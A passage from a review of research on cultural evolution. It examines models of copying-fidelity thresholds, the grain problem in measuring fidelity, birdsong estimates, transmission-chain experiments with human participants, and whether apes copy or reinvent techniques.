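The researchers ran each simulation for 200,000 generations, or 5 to 6 million years, which is roughly the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages separated. They counted a population as having cumulative culture if an individual with an average brain had less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the average level of knowledge alone. When everyone began as a social learner, cumulative culture emerged under a wide range of conditions once fidelity exceeded about 0.85. When everyone began by learning alone, which is probably closer to the real starting point, fidelity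 had to be almost 1.

Even populations of social learners did not develop cumulative culture immediately. At first there was nothing to copy, so individuals who learned alone quickly took over. Social learning recovered only after these individuals had built up enough knowledge for others to copy.

High fidelity was not enough by itself. The simulation also pointed to three other conditions:

- The environment had to be rich, in the sense that a little knowledge greatly improved survival. Otherwise, knowledge could not pay for large brains.
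- Reproduction could not be too unequal. When the most knowledgeable individuals had most of the offspring, large-brained asocial learners spread quickly and left too little variation for social learning to evolve. Takeoff was most common when knowledge gave parents only a slight advantage.
- Individuals had to be fairly good at learning alone, but not too good. Poor asocial learners produced little worth copying, while very good ones had little need to copy.

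The threshold near 1 is probably too high for real species. In the model, social learners could miss the second of two learning stages, while asocial learners always got another chance. The researchers acknowledge that they "stacked the deck" against social learning and that this may exaggerate the result.

A more serious limitation is that fidelity stays fixed during each simulation. The model can show how much fidelity a takeoff requires, but not why selection would raise fidelity to that level. The researchers suspect that fidelity would rise if they let it evolve.

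Comparisons with living primates give the model mixed support, though they do not test the fidelity thresholds. Among simulated species that relied mainly on social learning, the correlation between brain size and group size was 0.72, compared with estimates of 0.48 to 0.61 for real primates. The correlation between brain size and the length of the juvenile period was only 0.17 in the simulation, compared with 0.61 in primates, although the juvenile period is defined slightly differently in the two cases.

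### Copying to save effort

Montrey and Shultz found conditions in which accurate copying can spread without crossing a fitness valley. Their model concerns a trait with several features, such as the length, width and balance of a spear. Individuals start with a guess about the best value of each feature, on a scale from 0 to 1, and improve it by trial and error. Copiers skip the trials and adopt another individual's values exactly.

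Let f be the average error of the initial guesses, c the cost of one trial, and v the number of trials' worth of evidence that an initial guess counts for. The best number of trials per feature is √(fv/c) − v. Accurate copying does not give the copier a better spear than other people have, so its only benefit is to save the cost of these trials. It can evolve if its cost per feature is below

√(cfv) − cv.

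With f = 0.5, c = 0.005 and v = 12, individuals make about 23 trials per feature, which reduces their average error from 0.5 to 0.17. These trials lower fitness by 0.113 per feature, so selection favours copying if it lowers fitness by less than that. For an easier problem with an initial error of 0.2, the limit falls to 0.05.

Accurate copying is more beneficial for complex traits because part of its burden is fixed. A brain capable of accurate imitation needs energy whether its owner copies one feature or a hundred. Suppose this fixed burden is 1 and copying each feature adds 0.05. In the example, copying saves 0.063 per feature after subtracting the 0.05, so it gives a net benefit only for traits with at least 16 features.

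Individual learning must also be common, because it produces the savings as well as the knowledge. With the same f and v, accurate copying can withstand the highest cost when individuals make 12 trials per feature, compared with only 4 for inaccurate copying. Montrey and Shultz conclude that the two kinds of social learning evolve under different conditions, which could explain why inaccurate copying is widespread and accurate copying is rare.

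This model has no valley because every adult already has a reasonably good trait to copy, so a rare copier saves as much effort as a common one. This is compatible with Boyd and Richerson's equations, where the valley also disappears if everyone can discover the skill alone and copying takes less effort than discovery. The disagreement is about how much our ancestors knew before they could copy accurately.

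The model explains accurate copying better than it explains cumulative culture. Copiers have the same advantage however common they become, so they replace individual learners completely. Nobody is then left to experiment, and the spear stays as good as the last individual learners made it.

Montrey and Shultz also introduce accurate copiers into a population where everyone learns alone, but most social species already copy inaccurately. They note that inaccurate copying would lower the average quality of traits and make accurate copying less worthwhile. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, by contrast, existing social learning makes takeoff easier. The difference matters for apes and early humans, who probably learned from one another long before they copied accurately.

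### When teaching takes time from discovery

Learners who spend longer with a teacher have less time to find improvements. Nakata and Takezawa (2023) simulated this trade-off in *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution*, using learners who search a network for goals. The nearest goal is one step from the start and earns 1 point, while the farthest is six steps away and earns 36. Teachers repeatedly lead their students along a path the teachers have found, and the students then explore alone.

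In a test with a five-step path, after one lesson, fewer than 6% of students reached the goal on their next attempt. More lessons make copying more accurate, so fidelity in this model depends on how long teaching lasts.

The value of teaching depended on how much a learner could achieve alone in a lifetime. With ten rounds per lifetime, individuals without teachers averaged 3.43 points. When teaching took up one to three of those rounds, later generations stayed at about that level, even after 7,000 generations. Scores rose above it with more teaching and were highest with nine rounds. With 5,000 rounds per lifetime, more teaching led to lower scores, and students who spent over 70% of their time with teachers did worse than individuals who explored alone.

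This agrees with Montrey and Shultz that hard problems favour accurate transmission. But Nakata and Takezawa set the amount of teaching themselves, so their results show when teaching would improve a culture but not whether selection would produce teaching. On the hardest task, a population that increased its teaching gradually would see no lasting benefit until teaching took up more than 30% of learning time.

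Accumulation was also much more likely if teachers sometimes took detours. It was rare if they always chose what they had learned to be the best action. Nakata and Takezawa suggest that the detours encouraged students to explore.

### One small change or a long coevolution?

Montrey and Shultz's model is the only one in which a population crosses the fidelity threshold in a single step, when a new ability to copy accurately appears and spreads. Even then, the population must already have complex traits and plenty of individual learning. The other models make a long coevolution more likely, although a small difference can determine whether it begins.

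The clearest example is Maisonneuve and Lehmann's (2026) *How does stochasticity in learning impact the accumulation of knowledge*, which starts with a population that does not learn. Small mutations change how much individuals invest in learning rather than having offspring, and how they divide their time between learning from a parent, learning from another adult and discovering things alone. Fidelity evolves too, because individuals who invest more in learning acquire a larger share of what their demonstrators know.

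When individual discovery is unproductive, learning never evolves. As discovery becomes more productive, learning can jump from zero to a substantial level. Once individuals learn, knowledge accumulates, which makes social learning more valuable and favours further investment in learning. A slight difference in how productive discovery is can thus separate a species that learns nothing from one with a large body of knowledge. Learning still evolves through many small mutations.

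This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the same investment improves both discovery and copying, so selection for better discovery also improves copying. If accurate copying needed separate brain machinery, the valley could return. The second is that people learn faster when there is more left to learn. *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation* (2020) criticises a series of coevolution models for assuming this. Without this assumption, the time and effort needed to learn limit knowledge, as in Mesoudi's model, and the feedback between knowledge and learning would weaken as culture grew.

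A small improvement in copying is therefore a plausible trigger only for a population already near a threshold. In the example where perfect copying uses up 30% of the skill's value, raising fidelity from 0.78 to 0.80 takes a population past the tipping point, and selection then favours still better copying. If fidelity rises from 0.40 to 0.42, selection pushes it back down. Something else would have to change first, such as more demonstrators or copying that uses up less of the skill's value.

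## Can fidelity and cumulative culture be measured?

Researchers would have to measure a species' fidelity to find out whether it was ever close enough to a threshold for slightly better copying to matter. But the models use "fidelity", or a stand-in term, to mean several different quantities, and an observer would have to count something different to measure each one.

| Quantity | Where it appears | Unit | What an observer would have to count |
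|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of acquiring a trait | Enquist and colleagues | Successes per attempt | Attempts to learn from someone who has the trait, and how many succeed |
| Accuracy per component | Andersson's glass-ceiling model | Correct components per component copied | The parts of a trait, and how many the learner gets right |
| Share of knowledge acquired | *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* | Percentage of what the demonstrator knows | Everything the demonstrator knows and everything the learner picks up |
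| Loss rate | Lewis and Laland | Losses per change in the repertoire | Every trait that a population gains or loses |
| Similarity of input and output | Many experiments | Centimetres, ratings or number of edits | Differences between the demonstrator's version and the learner's |

Converting one of these numbers into another requires further assumptions. For example, if errors are independent, a learner who copies each step with an accuracy of 0.85 has about a 4% chance of acquiring a whole 20-step recipe. The threshold of about 0.85 in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* therefore isn't necessarily more demanding than the threshold of 0.5 for a single trait with two demonstrators.

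### Does a species have one level of fidelity?

*Understanding Cultural Fidelity* (Charbonneau, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of fidelity. Episodic fidelity is how closely a learner's version matches the demonstrator's on one occasion. Propensity fidelity is how reliably a way of learning, such as imitation, produces close matches. Generalized fidelity is a species' overall level of fidelity across everything it copies. Charbonneau accepts using the first two to explain why particular traditions last. But claims that humans are special because they copy more accurately depend on generalized fidelity, which Charbonneau argues nobody has defined in a usable way.

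One difficulty is that the most accurate way of learning depends on the tradition. If researchers record only whether a learner lifts or slides a puzzle box's door, emulation can be as faithful as imitation. Imitation does better with details like a paper plane's hidden crease, but emulation may do better with stone tools. No two stones are alike, so a learner who repeats a demonstrator's exact blows is likely to ruin the tool, while one who aims for the same intermediate shapes can adjust. Truskanov and Prat similarly argue in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world* that copying by trial and error may be more robust than precise imitation when conditions vary.

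Fidelity also has no common scale. Linguists count the letters that must be changed to turn one word into another. Archaeologists measure lengths and angles, and some experimenters ask people to rate similarity from one to seven. Charbonneau asks how many typos would equal a six-degree difference in an arrowhead's notches. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues give a seemingly general definition of fidelity as the degree to which social learning preserves information. However, researchers cannot observe the information in two people's heads, so they have to compare what those people do or make.

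Charbonneau found no attempt to measure overall fidelity and compare it across species. A chart in a 2017 book by Laland places humans above other animals on a scale of fidelity but gives no values. Charbonneau suggests ranking instead, by testing whether one way of learning is more faithful than another across many traditions and species. Rankings could support the claim that humans copy more accurately than chimpanzees, but showing that the two species are on opposite sides of a threshold requires actual values.

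### The grain problem

Suppose a toolmaker shows a pupil a teardrop-shaped handaxe 15 centimetres long, and the pupil makes one of the same shape but only 10 centimetres long. The copy is faithful if the handaxe is described only by its shape, but not if the description includes its length.

Charbonneau and Bourrat (2021), in *Fidelity and the grain problem in cultural evolution*, call the precision of a description its grain. They use a hypothetical trait to show that the same learners' results can give different measures of fidelity, depending on the grain. The trait varies continuously, and learners' results form a bell curve around the demonstrator's value. If an investigator divides the scale into five narrow classes, 33% of learners match the demonstrator. With three wider classes, 68% do. If the investigator records only whether learners have the trait at all, the figure is 95%.

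A copy that is faithful in fine detail is always faithful when described more coarsely, but the reverse may not hold. For example, a potter who copies a carnelian pot in scarlet has reproduced the color red but not the exact shade.

How finely a trait is described can determine whether its measured fidelity is above the threshold for persistence. With two demonstrators per learner, a trait with a fidelity of 0.33 dies out, while one with a fidelity of 0.68 settles at about 78% of the population. Both results could describe the same handaxes, because an exact length can disappear while handaxes of roughly that length persist. The simple model suits the coarse description better, since it assumes that a learner who fails has nothing to pass on, and a learner who gets the exact length wrong still has a handaxe that others can copy.

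Even the distinction between imitation and emulation can depend on how finely an action is described. In one set of experiments, infants watched an adult switch on a light box by pressing it with the forehead. Most infants also used their heads, although their hands would have been easier, which looks like imitation. Charbonneau and Bourrat describe unpublished work in which György Gergely and Ildikó Király recorded which part of the head the infants used and found that it was usually the mouth or nose. At this finer grain, the infants were emulating, because they reproduced the adult's goal of pressing the box with the head but not the movement. This is a problem for *Replication and emergence in cultural transmission*, which proposes that people copy actions with high fidelity, largely regardless of what the actions are for, because someone still has to decide how precisely to describe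 an action.

Investigators who can choose how coarsely to describe a cultural trait can always find high fidelity. Charbonneau and Bourrat accuse some supporters of memes of exploiting this, memes being supposed units of culture that replicate much as genes do. Lasagne and ravioli differ in shape and preparation, but if both are described only as pasta, people have copied pasta perfectly. A coarse enough description leaves out any copying error, so no observation could count against meme theory.

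The most practical answer is to use function to set the grain at which copies are compared. In an example of Charbonneau's, an archaeologist who studies pots as containers for liquid compares their shape and material, while a colleague who studies decoration compares the painted patterns. They can reach opposite conclusions about the fidelity of the same copy without contradicting each other. For the handaxe, this means asking whether the missing five centimetres make it worse at cutting.

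This works only if researchers know which details affect the function. For example, models of how dairy farming favoured genes for digesting milk usually record only whether a population used milk. That is often enough, but cheese and yoghurt contain less lactose than milk, so people who cannot digest milk can eat them.

Charbonneau and Bourrat suggest studying the same tradition at several grains of description to find where changing the grain further stops affecting the result. Geneticists have less need to do this because the chemical units of DNA fix the grain. The field could also agree on a grain for each type of tradition, though that would remain a convention. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) argue in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* that the grain partly determines whether people seem to preserve traditions or reconstruct them.

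Charbonneau and Bourrat argue that even if humans copied more faithfully than apes at every grain, this would only describe a difference between the species, and researchers would still need to explain it by studying how each species learns. This objection is less serious for threshold models, which show what follows from a given level of fidelity, whatever its cause. It does apply to anyone who uses "fidelity" to explain how humans copy so well.

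### What the existing estimates measure

The most detailed estimates come from birdsong. Lachlan, Ratmann and Nowicki (2018), in *Cultural conformity generates extremely stable traditions in bird song*, recorded 615 male swamp sparrows in six American populations. Each male sings about three kinds of syllable, and a computer program sorted the recorded syllables into 160 types. The researchers then simulated populations of learners to find error rates and learning habits that reproduced the observed mixture of common and rare types. Their best estimate was an error rate of 1.85% per syllable, with a plausible range of 0.62% to 4.65%. Enquist and colleagues had cited a much higher rate of 15–25% per generation.

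At that rate, a bird with three syllables has about a 5% chance of getting at least one wrong. The true error rate may be even lower, because the model counts syllables brought in by migrants as errors. The estimate also depends on how finely the songs are divided, since using fewer types would hide some errors. But the 160 types are not arbitrary. In one population, people who sorted the syllables by eye found 73 types and the program found 64, and the two sortings closely agreed about which syllables belonged together.

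A swamp sparrow's fidelity is about 0.98 if fidelity means accuracy, but about 0.2 if it means the probability of acquiring a trait, as Enquist and colleagues define it. A young male samples about five adults, who sing roughly 15 syllables between them, and keeps about three, so his chance of acquiring any particular syllable from an adult who sings it is about one in five. Multiplying this probability by the five demonstrators gives about 1, as expected when each generation sings as many syllables as the last.

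Lachlan and colleagues also found that young sparrows favour common syllables, which helps keep traditions stable. In the simulations that best fitted the data, 8.6% of syllable types were more than 500 years old. They conclude that precise transmission is no longer a fundamental difference between human and animal culture. Evidence from song alone can't support such a broad conclusion, because songbirds have brain circuits dedicated to learning song. But the findings are good evidence that accurate copying and long-lasting traditions are not enough to produce complex culture.

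Other songbirds copy less accurately. According to *Zebra Finch Song Phonology and Syntactical Structure across Populations and Continents*, young zebra finches learn about half of their song elements from their main tutor, though some copy almost perfectly and others copy very little. The paper suggests that zebra finches fall below a threshold of precision, which would explain why different populations sing so similarly. The figure of one half measures the share of a pupil's song that came from the tutor, so it doesn't show how much of the tutor's song the pupil learned.

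Researchers also have to choose what to compare a song with. *Variation in song structure does not predict associative learning performance* describes colonies of zebra finches whose founding males all learned the same song. The researchers compared later birds' songs with that original, so a bird that perfectly copied a tutor whose song had drifted from the original would get a low score. They describe their measure as fidelity to a tradition rather than accuracy in copying a tutor.

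For people, Enquist and colleagues relied on correlations such as those between parents and children. These are poor estimates of fidelity because they also depend on what children learn elsewhere. Suppose half of all parents can tie a knot, and a lesson from one of them succeeds 90% of the time. If children have no other teachers, the correlation between parents and children is about 0.90. If every child also has an 80% chance of learning the knot from neighbours, the correlation falls to about 0.29, although the parents' lessons work just as well. Parents and children may also resemble each other because they share genes or surroundings.

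Experiments can measure errors more directly. Charbonneau cites work by Jelmer Eerkens suggesting that people don't notice errors of less than about 5% in properties such as an object's length or width, and so leave them uncorrected. These errors can accumulate so that if each copy is typically 3% too long or too short, at random, the hundredth copy will typically differ from the original by about 30%.

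### Which changes count as cumulative?

Testing a threshold requires a way to recognise cumulative culture as well as a measure of fidelity. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, propose four core criteria. Someone must change a behaviour, others must learn the change socially, the change must improve performance, and the process must repeat to produce successive improvements.

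They also list five extended criteria, which they find in human culture but not, so far, in other species:

- Some traits depend on others, as calculus depends on arithmetic.
- One line of traits branches into several, as when both bows and spear-throwers launch projectiles.
- People combine traits from different lines.
- A trait acquires a new function. Ship rudders, for example, use iron hinges that people first made for castle and cathedral doors.
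- New traits create new goals, as cars created a demand for better tyres.

Whether homing pigeons show cumulative culture depends on the criteria chosen. In an experiment by Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro, a pigeon learned a route home over 12 flights and then flew it 12 times with an inexperienced partner. The researchers repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a new one, for five generations. The final routes were shorter than those of single birds or unchanging pairs that had flown repeatedly.

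Mesoudi and Thornton conclude that the pigeons meet all four core criteria. The pigeons meet none of the extended criteria, because they refine a single route towards a fixed optimum. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reproduces the improvement with simulated navigators that lack sophisticated communication or thought, so meeting the core criteria may not require anything like accurate imitation.

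Borg, Buskell and colleagues (2022), in *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, use a weaker definition, which requires only that a population modifies socially learned traits and retains the modifications. The pigeons meet this definition too. So would birds whose song changed step by step without improving, which Mesoudi and Thornton would exclude. Borg and colleagues want the definition to include neutral and harmful changes, as the theory of genetic evolution does. The weaker definition also avoids having to decide what improvement means in art, a difficulty that *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* raises about music. But it makes cumulative culture too common to explain what is unusual about humans. Borg and colleagues instead attribute human distinctiveness to culture that is both cumulative and unbounded, meaning that no limit is set in advance on the new traits it can produce.

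A stricter test is whether a trait exceeds what one individual could invent alone. *Cumulative culture in nonhumans* reports that no other species in the review by Dean and colleagues passed it. It is unclear whether the pigeons pass, because the answer depends on how long an individual gets to try. Birds flying alone did not find routes as short in the experiment, but one might with enough flights.

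The test is even harder to apply to people. Mesoudi and Thornton point out that participants bring a great deal of cultural knowledge to experiments, which last a few hours instead of a lifetime. They suggest measuring how likely a naive individual is to discover a trait, or how long it takes, without setting a sharp cut-off. A simulation can easily set one, such as the 0.1% used in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, but nobody could measure that probability for a real person.

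The models differ in which of these definitions they address. A trait survives only if fidelity times the number of demonstrators exceeds 1, but meeting this condition does not make a culture cumulative under any of the definitions. Henrich's model includes all the core criteria and none of the extended ones. Mesoudi and Thornton suspect that only the extended criteria account for human ecological success. If they are right, a species could pass Henrich's critical population size and keep improving a single skill without developing open-ended culture.

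## Do people in experiments need accurate copying to build on one another's work?

People in experiments often improve on one another's work without copying it accurately, at least when they can see from a finished product how to make it. Teaching helps more when they can't. But most of these experiments compare kinds of information rather than levels of fidelity, so they are poor tests of a threshold.

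Some of these experiments use transmission chains. Others use replacement groups, in which several people are present at once and newcomers gradually replace earlier members until none of the original group remains. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* describes early experiments in which replacement groups built paper planes, or towers of spaghetti and modelling clay. Later planes flew further and later towers were taller, even though a different person made each attempt.

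Such improvement doesn't show that people achieve more together than alone, because one person who built ten planes would probably improve too. Some critics therefore want a control in which individuals get as much time as a whole chain. If four people have 25 minutes each, someone working alone would get 100. Only a handful of experiments have included this control, according to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024).

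### When a finished product is enough

Caldwell and Millen divided 700 people into 70 small groups for the paper-plane experiment in *Social Learning Mechanisms and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2009). They varied whether participants could watch others folding, inspect finished planes or be taught. Any one of these was enough for the planes to improve.

This result may not apply to harder tasks. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* (Zwirner and Thornton, 2015) points out that most people have made a paper plane before and that the folds are visible on the finished product. It describes two less familiar tasks in which seeing the process did matter. Helen Wasielewski asked groups to build weight-bearing devices from reeds and clay, and the devices improved only when participants could watch others at work. However, participants who saw only finished devices did not know how well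 those devices had performed, which may have disadvantaged them. In the other task, participants designed fishing nets on a computer. Those who saw how others had made their nets did better than people working alone, while those who saw only the finished nets did not.

Zwirner and Thornton tried a task between these extremes. They gave 190 people five minutes to make a basket from 13 materials, including newspaper, string, skewers and bubble wrap, and then carry as much rice as possible over five metres. Ten chains of six people could inspect earlier baskets, ten could watch earlier builders, and ten received spoken teaching. Another ten people each made six baskets alone.

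The baskets carried more rice over time in all four conditions, with no significant difference between conditions. People who saw only finished baskets copied least accurately, judging by how often they changed materials, but their baskets still improved. But with only ten chains per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for teaching, and six of the ten best final baskets came from taught chains.

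Teaching had a much clearer effect on durability. Excluding the first basket in each series, only 1 of 50 baskets broke in the taught chains, compared with 10 when participants watched, 14 when they inspected finished baskets and 15 when they worked alone. Zwirner and Thornton suggest that teachers could warn about weaknesses that appear only in use. The researchers would have missed this benefit if they had measured only the weight of rice.

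### When teaching makes a difference

In *The value of teaching increases with tool complexity in cumulative cultural evolution*, Lucas, Kings and colleagues tested more directly whether complexity matters. They recruited 624 people to make containers for marbles. Some folded floating trays from waterproof paper, and the rest made carriers from pipe cleaners, whose fuzzy surface hides how the pieces join. In a pilot study, people could copy the trays by looking at them but needed the maker's help to copy the carriers accurately.

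For each kind of container, the researchers ran 30 chains of ten people and split the chains equally between inspecting, watching and teaching. Everyone in these chains could get information from others for seven minutes. Another 24 people each made ten containers alone.

The paper trays improved equally in all conditions. With pipe cleaners, taught chains improved faster than chains that watched, but not clearly faster than chains that inspected finished carriers. The comparison with watching is also not entirely fair, because the time limit meant that watchers missed part of the construction, while the other two groups could learn about the whole design. After someone made an especially good carrier, the next design usually performed worse, partly because an exceptional result owes something to luck. This drop was smaller with teaching, which is further evidence that teaching helps.

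Stone flaking is harder still. Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, asked 184 people to make sharp flakes by striking a lump of flint with a hammerstone. In basic teaching, the tutor could slow down, turn to give a clear view and adjust the pupil's grip. Other tutors could also use gestures, or gestures and speech. The table gives the researchers' estimates for the first learner in a chain, who learned from a trained experimenter:

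| How participants learned | Usable flakes | Share of flakes that were usable | Chance that a blow produced a usable flake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examining finished flakes | 15.8 | 55% | 3% |
| Watching the tutor | 18.3 | 58% | 4% |
| Basic teaching | 19.6 | 72% | 6% |
| Teaching with gestures | 21.7 | 72% | 7% |
| Teaching with speech | 25.2 | 73% | 10% |

Watching had no clear advantage over examining finished flakes, while speech roughly tripled the chance that a blow would work. By the fifth learner, however, performance was similar in every condition. Correct advice about the angle of the stone's edge disappeared especially quickly. Because the chains started with experts, the experiment shows how fast a skill decays but doesn't test whether people can build on it.

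The results also depend on very short lessons, which gave each participant five minutes to learn a craft that normally takes years. Morgan and colleagues suspect that more time would at first widen the differences between conditions, but they accept that performance might eventually converge. Each condition also had only six chains, so only six people per condition learned directly from a trained experimenter.

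Derex and Brand report in *Studying long-term evolutionary processes over short time scales* that experiments with other kinds of stone tool have not consistently found the same benefits from teaching and language. They also describe an experiment, published in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, in which people taught by speech alone did worse than people taught by gesture alone. Some movements may be too hard to put into words. A richer form of communication therefore doesn't always transmit a skill more accurately.

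### Copying what works

Chains can improve despite inaccurate copying because people copy successful designs more closely than unsuccessful ones. In the basket experiment, participants who knew how well the previous basket had performed changed more of the materials if it had carried little rice. Lucas and colleagues likewise found that learners made closer copies of paper trays that held more marbles.

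Suppose, for example, that every design is either good or bad, and that a learner who fails to reproduce one kind makes the other. If learners reproduce both kinds 70% of the time, half of all designs end up good. If they reproduce good designs 80% of the time and bad ones only 40% of the time, three-quarters end up good. Average fidelity is 70% in both cases, so measuring it would miss the difference that allows the second population to do better.

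Derex and colleagues cite a large online experiment in which selectively copying successful solutions was enough for cumulative improvement. Participants did not need to understand accurately why a solution worked.

In a separate experiment published in 2019, Derex and three co-authors measured this understanding. They gave students in Lille a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes. Each student had five attempts to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The students formed 14 chains of five, and each newcomer saw the previous student's last two arrangements of the weights and the resulting speeds.

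Between the first and fifth students in a chain, average speed on the final attempt rose from 124 to 146 metres per hour, close to the maximum of about 154. The students' understanding did not improve. When the researchers showed them ten pairs of wheels and asked which of each pair would be faster, the first students got 4.6 right on average and the fifth got 4.5, compared with the 5 expected from guessing.

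In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but the wheels improved no faster. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and how they are balanced around it, but most theories covered only one of these factors or neither. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, probably because they tried a narrower range of arrangements.

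The wheel experiment is good evidence that people can improve something they don't understand, but it doesn't show that they can do so with inaccurate copying. The researchers gave each newcomer the exact positions of the weights, so students could reproduce an arrangement perfectly. The gains might disappear if students had to work out the positions from a brief look at a moving wheel.

The students also avoided changes that reduced both acceleration and speed, so they were not guessing blindly, as the cognitive scientist Olivier Morin pointed out in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* cites a second experiment with the same set-up in which understanding did help improve performance. Another objection, in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens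 of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, is that participants in these experiments had learned basic physics at school, so their intuitions may be a poor guide to those of early humans.

### Can a chain beat one person who works as long?

Derex and colleagues tested the equal-time control with a computer game in which players combine resources to discover tools, then use the tools to carve totem poles. They compared 53 chains of four students, who had 25 minutes each, with 53 students who played alone for four 25-minute sessions on different days. At the start of each session after the first, players received a record of how to make everything discovered so far, but they had to rebuild the tools before using them.

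Scores rose along the chains, but students who played alone for the same total time scored much higher, in large part because they had more practice. By the fourth session, lone players needed an average of 3.2 minutes to rebuild their tools, while the fourth player in a chain needed 8.7 minutes to rebuild a smaller set. This left lone players 87% of the session for new discoveries, compared with 65% for the chain players.

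Other experiments have found smaller differences between chains and individuals. In Fay and colleagues' paper-plane experiment, people who made eight planes alone improved about as much as chains in which each person learned from one predecessor. In Lucas and colleagues' experiment, people made carriers from pipe cleaners. Chains with teaching improved about as fast as individuals who made ten carriers each, while the other chains improved more slowly.

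Derex and colleagues dispute the conclusion that these experiments don't demonstrate cumulative culture, arguing that equal total time is not a neutral comparison. Someone who keeps playing gains practice and remembers failed combinations, which the record in a chain leaves out. Long sessions are also tiring. Students who played for 50 minutes without a break tried about 210 combinations in the first half and 176 in the second.

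The control tests whether several people achieve more than one person would in the same hours of work. Cumulative culture does not require this. A person who lived for a thousand years might well make better boats than forty generations of boatbuilders, but nobody lives that long. For a population, the important thing is whether a newcomer can start from a higher point than earlier people did. The tenth person in a taught pipe-cleaner chain could, because after one period of teaching they made a carrier about as good as the tenth attempt of somebody working alone.

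The totem game also shows why improvement over a few generations may not continue. Each generation of chain players spent about 1.6 minutes more rebuilding tools than the one before. If that trend continued, rebuilding would take up the whole session after about ten more generations, and progress would stop, as in Mesoudi's model of learning costs.

### Why the experiments don't locate a threshold

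In the stone-flaking chains, each learner had one demonstrator. More accurate copying in such a chain only delays a trait's loss, so the chain cannot reveal the threshold of accuracy needed for a trait to survive.

Giving each learner two demonstrators creates a fidelity threshold of 0.5, but a short experiment could easily miss it. Suppose that everyone in a large population starts with the trait. After ten generations, 13% still have it if fidelity is 0.45, and 42% if fidelity is 0.55. The first share will continue falling toward zero, while the second will fall further and level off at about a third. A researcher who stopped at ten generations would see that better copying helps, but would miss this difference in the long-run outcomes.

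Giving participants different kinds of information also changes more than how accurately they copy. A teacher can explain how to reproduce a pipe-cleaner carrier and suggest how to improve it, so a better result might come from more accurate copying, more useful innovation or both. Copying accuracy and innovation are separate parameters in a threshold model.

*Cumulative culture in the laboratory* (Miton and Charbonneau, 2018) argues that theoretical claims are difficult to turn into laboratory tests. One problem is that the tasks are often very simple, so participants may perform a skill less well but rarely risk losing it altogether. Derex and Brand add that many tasks involve refining an existing object, which may require different abilities from creating a new and more complex one.

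Participants also tend to make a single attempt with no practice, as *Evaluating the relative contributions of copying and reconstruction processes in cultural transmission* points out, so changes between generations may reflect beginners' mistakes that would disappear with experience. Practice affected copying error in experiments that Derex and colleagues describe. When people shaped clay figurines to match the size of the previous one, the error was about 8% for experts and 15% for others.

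Researchers could control fidelity more directly. In *Evaluating the relative contributions*, learners practised a sequence of notes until they had played it correctly ten times in a row, though their timing could vary. This kept the accuracy of the notes at a fixed, high level. To look for a threshold, experimenters could stop practice at several levels of accuracy, or use a computer to alter a known share of the information each learner receives. They would also need at least two demonstrators per learner, a skill that people can't easily reinvent, and enough generations to distinguish a slow decline from a stable tradition.

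## Do other apes copy know-how or reinvent it?

Chimpanzees can learn from one another a skill that none of them discovered in months of trying, but it is still unclear whether they copy the technique or work it out afresh once others have drawn their attention to the right objects. The difference matters because improvements to a technique can accumulate over generations only if learners acquire the improved version.

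Know-how is knowledge of how to perform a technique, such as how to strike a nut with a stone. Tennie, Bandini and colleagues (2020), in *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures*, argue that apes learn from one another where to act and on what, but that each ape acquires the know-how by itself. They use the term "zone of latent solutions" for the behaviours that members of a species can invent without seeing them done. Humans also have such a zone but can go beyond it by copying. According to the strongest form of the hypothesis, apes never go beyond theirs in this way.

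The hypothesis still gives social learning a large role. A young chimpanzee who sits beside adults cracking nuts finds nuts, stones and broken shells in one place, and is much more likely to start hitting nuts than one who never comes across them together. Tennie and colleagues compare this to an altered telephone game. In the usual game, players whisper a sentence along a line, and errors accumulate until it may be unrecognisable. In their version, each player only taps the next one on the shoulder, and a helper behind each player whispers the sentence. Everyone ends up with nearly the same sentence although no player has copied another, so similar behaviour within a group is poor evidence of copying.

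Reinvention could also explain why some groups have a technique and others lack it. Suppose a chimpanzee has a 1 in 10,000 chance of inventing a technique without any social cue, and each skilled adult it spends time with adds a separate 30% chance of reinvention. A group of 50 would produce a first inventor only about once in 200 generations. But if every youngster spends time with five adults, an established technique settles at about 68% of the population. The equation is the same as for copying, with the chance of reinvention in place of fidelity. The tradition persists without copying because 0.3 × 5 is greater than 1, so a long-lasting tradition doesn't show that the chimpanzees copy.

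### Testing apes that have never seen the technique

To find out whether apes need to copy a technique, researchers give naive apes all the necessary materials but no demonstration. If the apes produce the technique anyway, they don't need to copy it. Tennie and colleagues now require at least two apes to invent the technique independently, so that a conclusion about the whole species doesn't rest on one unusually clever ape.

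Some techniques from the wild have passed this baseline test. For example, *Spontaneous reoccurrence of "scooping", a wild tool-use behaviour, in naïve chimpanzees* reports that captive chimpanzees reinvented the stick-scooping technique that wild chimpanzees use to collect algae.

Failures are harder to interpret. If each ape has a 5% chance of inventing a technique in the time allowed, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 apes in a test will invent it. A review, *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use*, describes five chimpanzees who, when tested alone, invented only part of a sequence for modifying a tool, while some chimpanzees in a group without a demonstrator eventually discovered all of it.

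Mesoudi and Thornton's objection that experiments last hours instead of a lifetime applies to these tests too. Tennie and colleagues reply that apes often reinvent techniques quickly, but this answers the objection only for the techniques that apes do reinvent.

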